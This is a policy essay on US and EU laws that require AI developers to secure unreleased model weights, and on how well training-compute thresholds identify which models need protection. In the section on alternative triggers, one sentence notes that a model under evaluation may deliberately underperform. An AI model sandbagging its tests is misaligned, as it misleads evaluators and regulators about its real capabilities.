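California has moved back towards parts of SB 1047. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). That month he also signed SB 813, which Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks* describes as a framework for independent assessments of AI systems' safety risks. In November, he announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of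 California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If those standards cover weight security, the Attorney General could measure a developer's defences against them instead of the developer's own promises.

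## New York's RAISE Act and the federal measures that used the same threshold

New York and the federal government have also tied weight security to training with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows SB 53, although the version the legislature first passed was closer to SB 1047. A 2023 federal executive order required developers to report how they protected their weights, and a January 2025 export rule set detailed conditions for storing weights abroad. President Trump revoked the order, and the Commerce Department does not enforce the rule.

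### The RAISE Act as passed in 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It placed the security duty on "large developers", which had trained at least one such model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train them. The act set no revenue threshold, so it would have covered the laboratory that raised $3 billion but had no product to sell.

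The cost test counted only the "final training run". The legislature probably chose the word "final" to exclude the smaller experimental runs that developers usually make first. But the developer in the example trains its model in two stages, spending $86 million on pre-training and $70 million on reinforcement learning. If each stage is a separate run, the final one costs less than $100 million and the act does not cover the model, even though the two stages together cost $156 million.

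The 2025 text also had a rule for distilled models, which neither California text has. A smaller model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model if its own final training run cost more than $5 million. At the example's prices, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of the main threshold.

If the developer uses text from its finished model to train a smaller one with 50 billion parameters, the training takes 3 × 10^24 operations and costs about $4.2 million, just under the cost at which the law would cover the smaller model. With 100 billion parameters and the same data, training would cost about $8.4 million, and the developer would have to protect both models.

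This rule covered distilled models that a compute threshold alone would miss, but only if the small model had "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the large one. A developer could dispute the similarity until it had tested the small model, and someone might steal the weights before then. Still, the developer would already know what the large model could do, so it would have good reason to protect the small one from the start.

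The security duty resembled SB 1047's. A large developer had to implement a written protocol describing reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorised access and misuse, "including by sophisticated actors". The protections had to reduce the risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from crimes committed by an AI model.

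New York's deadline came later than SB 1047's. The protocol had to be in place before the developer used the model for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. In the example, that is day 164, after all training has finished. An earlier draft from the New York State Senate required companies training their first frontier model to have the cybersecurity part of the protocol ready before training, and it also required yearly outside audits. The legislature dropped both requirements before passing the bill.

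### The RAISE Act as enacted

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which replaced the whole text with one modelled on SB 53. The new text appears in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026).

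| | Passed in June 2025 | Enacted after amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Developer threshold | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Group revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| Distilled models | Included if the final training run cost over $5 million | No special rule |
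| Security duty | Reasonable protections | The developer's own published practices for unreleased weights |
| Report of a theft | Within 72 hours, if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Within 72 hours, if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The amendments did not resolve Hochul's objection as it applied to weight security. They removed the requirement that protections be reasonable and added no specific measures. The enacted provision on weights matches SB 53's, so a developer decides for itself which attackers to defend against. The small model that costs $8.4 million to train no longer counts as a frontier model.

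The amendments may have improved the timing, however. Like SB 53, the enacted version applies to anyone who has started training a frontier model, so the developer needs a framework as soon as training starts. But the act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If a developer trains its model in Texas and has no staff working on it in New York, the act does not apply until someone deploys or operates the model in New York.

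This could matter for the theft on day 200, when an engineer sells the weights to a criminal group before the model is on sale. Under the 2025 text, if the model met the cost test and had a link to New York, the developer would have had to report the theft by day 233, three days after discovering it. The state could have sought up to $10 million for a breach of the act without proving that the theft had hurt anyone. Under the enacted text, the developer does not have to report the theft until it results in injury or death. The state can seek at most $1 million if the developer broke its own framework, and only if the act already covers the model.

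New York's final act is still somewhat stricter than California's SB 53. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" cybersecurity, while SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" it. A vague promise would therefore be harder to defend in New York. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York, while California usually allows 15 days.

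New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the system. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the office, renew it every two years and pay for the office's work. The statement covers information such as ownership and contacts, so it would not reveal weak security. The office can make rules to implement the act, and may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, but it has no clear power to set a minimum level of security.

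In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced another bill, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026). It would require the office to set minimum standards for frontier AI frameworks, to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. If those standards covered weight security, developers could no longer satisfy the law by making modest security commitments and keeping them.

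### Executive Order 14110: reporting without a standard

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, the order required companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models to report to the federal government. Until the Commerce Department set other technical conditions, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

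Companies had to report on current and planned training, including the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected it from sophisticated threats. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights and how those weights were protected. The duty began earlier than SB 53's because it covered planned training. The developer in the example would have had to describe its defences before starting its 163 days of training.

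The order did not require those defences to be adequate. A company that truthfully reported storing its weights on a poorly guarded server would have met the reporting duty. But the government would have known about the problem and could have warned the company or argued for stronger rules. A company can also list its missing defences in a confidential report without revealing them to thieves, which it cannot do in a framework published under SB 53.

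The order therefore solved part of the information problem that SB 53 leaves open. But it required no independent audit of weight security to check whether companies' reports described their defences accurately. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### The AI Diffusion rule: a standard for weights abroad

A week earlier, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had issued the AI Diffusion rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bureau adopted a presumption of denial for these licences because a single leak could spread a model around the world.

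The bureau justified the threshold by saying that compute was a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and that controls on weaker models would have been ineffective, because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. It acknowledged that better measures of capability might emerge and said it would consider them.

The rule also covered weights produced abroad if the developer had trained the model on chips made with US technology. The example's developer uses such chips, so it could not have avoided the rule by training in Europe. The licence requirement depended on how many operations had already been performed. On day 90, the pre-trained checkpoint had taken only 6.2 × 10^25 operations, so the rule would not have stopped the developer from copying it to a poorly guarded data centre abroad. From day 147, the same transfer would have required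 a licence or an exception.

The main exception was for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan. They could store the weights abroad without a licence, except in Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Code of Federal Regulations' *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* made this depend on the security of the facility. The conditions appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, and include the following:

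- The facility meets security requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor confirms this every year.
- The weights are on dedicated devices that no other organisation uses.
- The core server area has no windows, and the site has either a guard patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.
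- The operator monitors and limits how much data can leave through every interface that gives access to the weights.
- The operator vets people with unescorted access, excludes those who have worked for the government, intelligence services or military of an embargoed country, and runs a programme against insider threats.

The rule set specific limits on data leaving the facility. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow, well-defined set of functions, such as sending the model questions and receiving answers. The operator also had to review and secure it against extraction.

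Suppose each of the example model's 500 billion parameters takes up two bytes. The weights then fill one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes, and six months is about 15.8 million seconds. The stricter requirement therefore applies to any interface that can output more than

10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second.

A researcher who receives 100 tokens of text per second, at about four bytes per token, gets 400 bytes per second. At that rate, sending out the whole file would take about 79 years. An ordinary file transfer would far exceed the limit. An inspector could check this with a calculator and a record of the interface's output. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, calls for hardened interfaces but gives no such figure.

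The Diffusion rule was more specific than SB 1047, SB 53 or the AI Act, but it applied only when weights left the United States or were transferred abroad. A US company that kept every copy in the country did not have to provide any of these protections. If the company kept one copy on dedicated devices in Germany and another on a poorly guarded server in Texas, a thief could steal the Texas copy. The conditions would have helped keep weights from spreading through foreign data centres, but they could not replace a duty to protect the original copy.

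### Open weights and the rule's withdrawal

The Diffusion rule did not restrict open-weight models. A developer barred from storing a closed model in an insecure foreign data centre could still publish the weights for anyone to download, including people in embargoed countries. The guidelines expressly exempted intentional publication.

The bureau argued that open weights helped independent researchers, small companies and governments study and use AI. It said that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now", that the most advanced open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that none was known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models could close that gap or pass 10^26 operations as they improve. The Code of Practice instead exempts a closed model from its security commitment if a more capable open-weight model already exists.

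It is reasonable to treat publication differently from theft, because a developer can test a model before publishing its weights and decide whether release is acceptable, while a theft removes that choice. But the Diffusion rule did not require developers to do this testing. Publishing a model that could help someone build a biological weapon could do more harm than its theft by one criminal group.

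Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until 15 January 2026 to meet the main security conditions for storing weights. Before the first deadline, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. It also promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The exception and its security conditions were still in the federal code in August 2026, but that does not mean companies have to follow them.

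### Could federal law override the state duties?

Trump has also tried to limit state regulation of AI. On 11 December 2025, he signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Federal law can override state law (pre-emption), but a president cannot repeal a state law by order. An agency challenging SB 53 would need a legal basis, which the courts could reject.

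The dispute was still going on in late November 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC argued that no president or agency can erase state AI laws and had contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025.

Congress has clearer power to override the states. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed pre-empting state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their draft would apply to state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would probably pre-empt the provisions on weights in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because they regulate how developers protect unreleased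 models.

One national set of rules is easier to follow than 50 state ones, but whether it benefits weight security depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. A federal minimum standard could require more protection than either state does. Pre-emption without such a standard would remove even the states' requirement that developers keep the security promises they wrote themselves. Providers that offer their models in the EU would still have to comply with the AI Act.

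The state laws remained in place in early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that November's midterm elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard.

### Security through defence contracts

Federal law has also begun to address AI security through procurement. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Department of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The framework is to cover the theft of AI systems, among other risks. Because the standards would apply through defence contracts, they could cover a supplier's model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, but would not bind a developer that sells nothing to the military.

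The statute directs the department to write the standards. They bind developers when the department includes them in its procurement rules or contracts. The department can then refuse to buy from a company with weak security, which may be a stronger incentive than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million.

How well a contract protects a model's weights depends on which copies it covers. If the example's developer supplies its model to the military, one copy may sit on a secure government network while another serves customers from a commercial data centre. Protecting only the government's copy would secure the military's systems, but a thief could take the same weights from the commercial data centre. To prevent that, the contract would have to cover the developer's whole operation, and some companies might refuse to bear the cost.

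The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also drafting technical guidance for AI data centres. The law firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes a draft that covers threats and security gaps and includes basic recommendations. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, but lawmakers or federal buyers could make parts of it binding by citing it in a law or contract.

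## How well compute picks out the models that most need protection

A law with a compute threshold can require a developer to guard a model that a thief would gain little by stealing, or it can leave a dangerous model with no security requirement. Raising the threshold makes the first mistake less common and the second more common.

Both already happen at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, compares models by a score that combines many tests of ability. These figures come from its table of May 2026:

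| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Score | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Closed |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | Closed |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | Closed |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | Open |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | Open |

GPT-4 is above the EU threshold, although anyone can now download a far more capable model. Training Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute as training Kimi K2.5, and the two models have roughly the same score. Epoch marks its compute figure for Grok 4 as speculative.

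The threshold misses Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but this does not harm weight security because their developers have published the weights. Missing an equally efficient model matters when its developer keeps the weights private. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, may be an example. Epoch AI thinks o4-mini probably took fewer than 10^25 operations to train because it is small, yet its score matches Grok 4's. A thief would have gained more from o4-mini than from GPT-4. The EU's count might still put o4-mini above the threshold because it includes compute used to generate private training data.

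### How many models are above the thresholds

In the fullest public count, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations by mid-2025. It believed another 22 were below that figure but could not rule them out. Its researchers checked recent releases by the large developers, the top models in the main test rankings and the most-downloaded large models. Where a developer had disclosed enough, they calculated compute from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the chips used and the training time. For many of the others, they inferred it from test scores.

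Those inferences are rough. When Epoch tried the method on models whose compute it already knew, the average error was a factor of 2.2. It estimated that Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, took 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold, but the actual figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. An outsider therefore can't say with confidence whether a security duty applies to a model near the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the existing regimes all rely on figures that developers report themselves.

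Even less is public about which models exceed California's threshold of 10^26. Only two of the 33 models had estimates above it: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch labeled speculative. The 2026 table adds Grok 4, no longer gives a figure for Claude Opus 4, and has none for most of the leading closed models released since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the largest training runs now likely exceed 10^26.

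Forecasts suggest that the number of models above compute thresholds will grow rapidly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It counted a model and all its later fine-tuned versions once, so a law that treats a modified model as a new one would cover more. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

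However, counting models overstates the burden of a security duty. Epoch's 33 models come from only 12 developers, and once a developer has secured its data centre for one model, it can keep others there at little extra cost. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code of Practice said they wrote its security chapter for 5 to 15 providers, and 12 is within that range.

As computing gets cheaper, the threshold will cover smaller companies. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of AI computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At the prices in the running example, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million today. At that rate, they would cost $7 million in 2.1 years and $3.5 million in 4.2. A company that spends $3.5 million on training can hardly pay for guards, vetting and specialised hardware as well. By then its model would be far behind the best open-weight models. The Code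 would probably exempt it for that reason, but the Act has no such exemption.

Some models are poor targets for theft, however much compute went into training them. Epoch's count includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3. A thief could do real harm by using a stolen copy to make deceptive footage without the owner's filters, but a video generator will not help anyone hack into a power station. A law with a threshold based on compute alone requires the same security for a video generator as for a language model that can write malicious code.

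### How the compute for a given ability falls

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. They improve the model's architecture, the training method and, above all perhaps, the data. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress and express it as a yearly factor. If an ability takes C₀ operations today and the factor is g, then after t years it takes

C = C₀ ÷ g^t

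In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Anson Ho estimates that the factor is around 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. Suppose that the example's model, which took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train, can hack at an expert level. The table shows how soon a developer could train a model with the same ability below each threshold.

| Yearly factor | Operations needed after one year | Time until below 10^26 | Time until below 10^25 |
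|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 7 weeks | 3.5 years |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2 weeks | 1 year |
| 50 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 9 days | 7 months |

California's threshold would stop covering models with this ability almost immediately, because the model exceeded it by only 10%. The EU threshold would cover them for longer, but only for about a year on Ho's central estimate.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls differ widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds the least compute any model used to reach each level of ability and measures how fast that minimum fell. A factor of 60 would mean that the requirement halves every two months. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a much lower range of 2 to 6 times a year. Ho lists reasons to distrust all such figures: developers often keep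 their training compute secret, they may tune models to the tests, and researchers have too little data on reinforcement learning to measure its gains. One critic argued that the true rate could be as little as a ninth of what Ho and colleagues had found in an earlier paper. Ho still thinks several-fold progress a year is likely, because different methods all support that conclusion.

Compute predicts ability better among the most advanced models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained only 32% of the variation across all the models, but between 80% and 90% of the performance of the best. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell by a factor of fifty in about two years. So a high threshold can pick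 out the models that are advancing the frontier, but it will stop catching models with a particular dangerous ability once other developers learn to produce that ability with less compute.

The frontier result may already be out of date, since the data end in March 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 but did better on several tests.

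### Shared progress and private progress

When an improvement reduces the compute needed to train a model, it matters a great deal for weight security who knows about it. If the whole field learns it, many companies can soon train a model with the same ability, and one of them will probably publish the weights, so a thief won't need to steal the original. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones on average. In this case, the falling compute requirement makes the threshold less effective, but it also weakens the reason for guarding the original model.

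If only one developer knows the improvement, its model is worth stealing because nobody else can make one like it. That developer might train a leading model with 9 × 10^24 operations and have no security duty in either California or the EU.

Mertens and colleagues found that, among smaller models, private techniques made some developers up to 61 times as efficient as others at turning compute into performance. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. That spread is wider than the tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds. Private techniques mattered much less for the strongest models, so up to early 2025 no developer seems to have had one good enough to replace most of the compute. A law that counts only compute depends on this remaining true.

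*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would have to lower a compute threshold once developers could train catastrophically dangerous models below it, and that compute rules would probably stop working if a single consumer chip were enough to train one. A duty to guard weights would then fail too, because almost anyone could train such a model at home.

### Distillation

Developers can also stay under a threshold through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. A fivefold cut would bring a near-copy of the example's model down to 2.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold but still above the EU's.

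Distillation can save much more if the developer wants only one narrow ability, and dangerous abilities are often narrow. Ho's evidence includes smaller models that the Chinese developer DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model, R1. On a mathematics test, R1 scored 97% and a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94%. The gap was wider on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 72%, the 32-billion-parameter model 62%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model 34%. A similar pattern in hacking or biology would produce small models that are weak in general but good at the specific task a thief wants them for.

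The extra training can be tiny. Ho reports that about four billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the formula C ≈ 6 · P · D gives

6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^9 ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 operations,

less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. The small model's earlier training counts as well, but the training of its teacher does not.

Distillation also limits what weight security can achieve, because a rival can train its own model on answers collected through another model's ordinary online service. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with its Claude models. Stolen weights are still more valuable, because they contain all of the model's abilities and a thief can use them without training a model.

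### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning then usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. In the running example, reinforcement learning adds 81%. The EU and SB 53 were right to include later training, because a threshold that left it out would now miss much of the training that makes a model capable. But the same amount of reinforcement learning still counts equally whether it trains a model on hacking exercises or on poetry.

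A developer or a thief can also get more from a trained model by letting it reason for longer before it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked US one addresses this inference compute. It cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways to reach frontier ability below a training threshold: letting a model reason for longer, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a model that is already trained.

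Adding inference compute to a threshold for weight security would make little sense, because nobody knows before training how long users will let the model reason, and anyone who steals the weights can decide that for themselves. The cost would not deter many thieves. At RAND's 2024 figure of half a cent per thousand tokens, a million tokens of reasoning on each of 1,000 problems would cost $5,000. Developers should therefore judge a model's value to a thief by what it can do with generous reasoning time, since a test that cuts the model off early will understate the danger.

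### Newsom's objection

The evidence on small models supports the main argument in Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047. Newsom (2024) warned in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that smaller, specialised models might prove at least as dangerous as those the bill covered, and that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He wanted rules based on evidence of the systems' actual risks.

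Compute thresholds can miss models that may need protection, such as ESM3, which was trained on biological data. Its training took about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of California's. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate it anyway, based on its capabilities. The Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, which is doubtful because its guidelines mainly cover models that generate language, images or video. President Biden's executive order would have covered such a model through a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological data, which neither California text includes.

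But a lower threshold for biology has drawbacks. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools take roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so many laboratories could afford to exceed a threshold low enough to cover them. Data quality also matters more in biology, and there is less evidence that extra compute makes these tools more capable. A university group could therefore face a heavy security duty for a model that poses little risk.

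Newsom also objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. That is a good objection to many AI rules but a weak one to rules for securing model weights, because a thief decides how to use a stolen model. A model that its owner used only to write advertisements could still write malicious code for the thief.

The danger from small models is a reason to add a test that covers them, but it doesn't show that large models need no protection. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, instead kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test, which exempts more developers. His objection to judging models by size applies at least as strongly to SB 53, although setting the threshold too high or too low does less damage there because SB 53 requires much less of developers.

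### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds concede most of this. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which models trained with more compute tend to predict text better, models that predict text better tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. Each link is imperfect, and the errors accumulate. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

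They answer that compute should be only a first filter, and that tests should then determine which safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that thresholds for compute, capability and risk have separate functions and cannot replace one another.

The timing argument is stronger for security than for most other duties, because a developer loses little by writing a risk report after testing the model but cannot recover stolen weights.

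Whether early protection is worth the money depends on how well the filter works. Suppose that strong defences cost an extra $10 million if they must be ready before training and not after the first tests. Suppose also that 10% of models above the threshold prove dangerous, and that weak early defences add a 2% chance of theft. Early protection then prevents the theft of a dangerous model with a probability of

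0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002,

and is worth its cost if such a theft would do more than $10 million ÷ 0.002 = $5 billion of damage. If half of the models above the threshold proved dangerous, the figure would drop to $1 billion. A crude filter can therefore justify early protection, but only against very large harms.

Two features of security count against relying on a compute threshold. First, security is expensive. Heim and Koessler recommend pairing crude measures with inexpensive, provisional requirements, and setting higher thresholds for stricter ones. Requiring a few more tests fits that advice, but requiring a developer to rebuild a data centre to keep out intelligence services does not. Second, a regulator cannot correct the mistake of overlooking a model, because the weights may already have been stolen, whereas a missed safety test can be run later.

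Both problems would be smaller if a law set stricter requirements at higher levels of compute. At 10^25 operations, it could require inexpensive measures such as a register of every copy and a short list of people with access. It could require specialised hardware and supply-chain controls only for much larger training runs, or for developers whose previous model had shown dangerous abilities. None of the three laws does this, although the Code of Practice comes close by tying its Security Goal to the abilities a provider expects its models to have.

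### Other ways to choose the models

Lawmakers could also replace compute or combine it with something else. The table compares the main candidates as triggers for a security duty.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Can cover small, efficient models? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | Yes | No | Misses cheap models for the same reason as compute |
| Company revenue | Yes | Yes | Misses well-funded companies with nothing to sell |
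| Company's total spending on AI development | Yes | Yes | Includes harmless models at large companies |
| Tests of the finished model | No | Yes | Results come after the weights exist |
| Tests of the developer's previous model | Yes | Yes | No help with new developers or sudden jumps in ability |
| Effective compute | Only as a forecast | Yes | No agreed way to measure it |

Effective compute is the number of training operations multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference model. If a developer trains with 10^25 operations and its methods are eight times as efficient as the reference model's, effective compute is 8 × 10^25. This accounts directly for algorithmic progress, but the result depends on which test the developer uses to measure efficiency. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now, partly because checking the figure could expose a company's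 technical secrets. They see more use for it inside companies, which have the data to calculate it.

Tests of the finished model measure its danger most directly. But evaluators struggle to prove that a model lacks an ability, since a different prompt or a little more training may bring it out. Developers can also choose easy tests, and a model may deliberately underperform. A technical measure, such as how well a model predicts text, is easier to obtain and improves more smoothly with compute, but Heim and Koessler caution that it may not accurately reflect the model's real-world impact.

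A test applied to the whole company, rather than to each model, suits security better than it suits most duties, because a company's models often share the same machines, staff and passwords. It would cover a small distilled model along with the model it was distilled from. It would also count the compute used for experiments, which Epoch AI finds to be most of developers' compute spending. New York's 2025 text used a partial version of this test, based on a developer's total training costs for frontier models only.

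A test based only on a company's spending would require a firm that spends heavily on models that rank advertisements to guard their weights against spies, but would place no duty on a small laboratory with a private breakthrough. A law could instead cover the general-purpose models of any company that spends above a set amount on developing them, and keep a compute threshold for everyone else. This would still miss the small laboratory's model if it took little compute to train, but no test applied before training could reliably catch it.

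### Changing a threshold

A fixed compute threshold will need revision, and it isn't obvious in which direction. Heim and Koessler give reasons for both. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold, so that it keeps covering the same abilities. Cheaper chips and a better understanding of which models are harmless are reasons to raise it. Society may also get better at withstanding attacks, which would make the same ability less risky.

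The best argument for raising a weight-security threshold is that open-weight models keep improving, which makes older closed models less worth stealing. The best argument for lowering it is that unpublished advances can let a developer train a valuable model with little compute. Any single threshold will therefore either cover older models that need less protection or miss valuable ones trained with little compute.

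SB 1047 would have given the task to a state agency, which was to issue regulations by 2027 and every year after. The agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the requirement that training cost more than $100 million. At the running example's prices, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. Even with the compute threshold lowered to 10^25, models trained with between 10^25 and 7 × 10^25 operations would have stayed outside the bill.

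Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but the changes take effect only if the legislature passes a new law. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how complicated a definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Those criteria favour compute over tests of a model's abilities, though the department could still recommend a lower compute threshold, an additional biology threshold or a different revenue test.

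The EU can change its threshold faster, because Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend it by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Act requires the Commission to consider algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, so that the threshold reflects "the state of the art". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically, and cites a proposal to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically.

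Raising it that far would have reduced Epoch's mid-2025 list from 33 models to two, plus any models without a compute estimate that were above the new threshold. It would also have removed the presumption from a model trained with as much compute as GPT-5, if Epoch's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 is right. Heim and Koessler still interpret the Act as favouring a higher threshold, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which keep changing.

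They also consider a threshold that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the largest training run so far. The largest that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26, which would give a threshold of 5 × 10^25. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the threshold would be around 2.5 × 10^26 a year later, and the example's model would no longer reach it. But developers rarely publish their compute, so a company could not be sure before training whether its model would reach the threshold. Knowing this in advance is the main advantage of counting compute.

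In 2026 the EU debated amendments to the AI Act called the Digital Omnibus, but in September *Beyond Training* still listed the 10^25 threshold as in force.

### Contesting the result for one model

The AI Act also lets the Commission correct the threshold's result for individual models, whether they fall above or below it. A provider whose model is above the threshold can ask for an exception, but this helps less with security than with other duties.

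A provider that notifies the Commission before training can offer only a forecast, because it has no test results yet. It could point to a narrow set of training data, or to a smaller model of the same design that performed poorly. If it waits for test results, it will already have paid for the early protection.

The Commission can act on a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, data quality, abilities and number of users, among other criteria. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market, but popularity is a poor indicator of what a thief could do with the weights.

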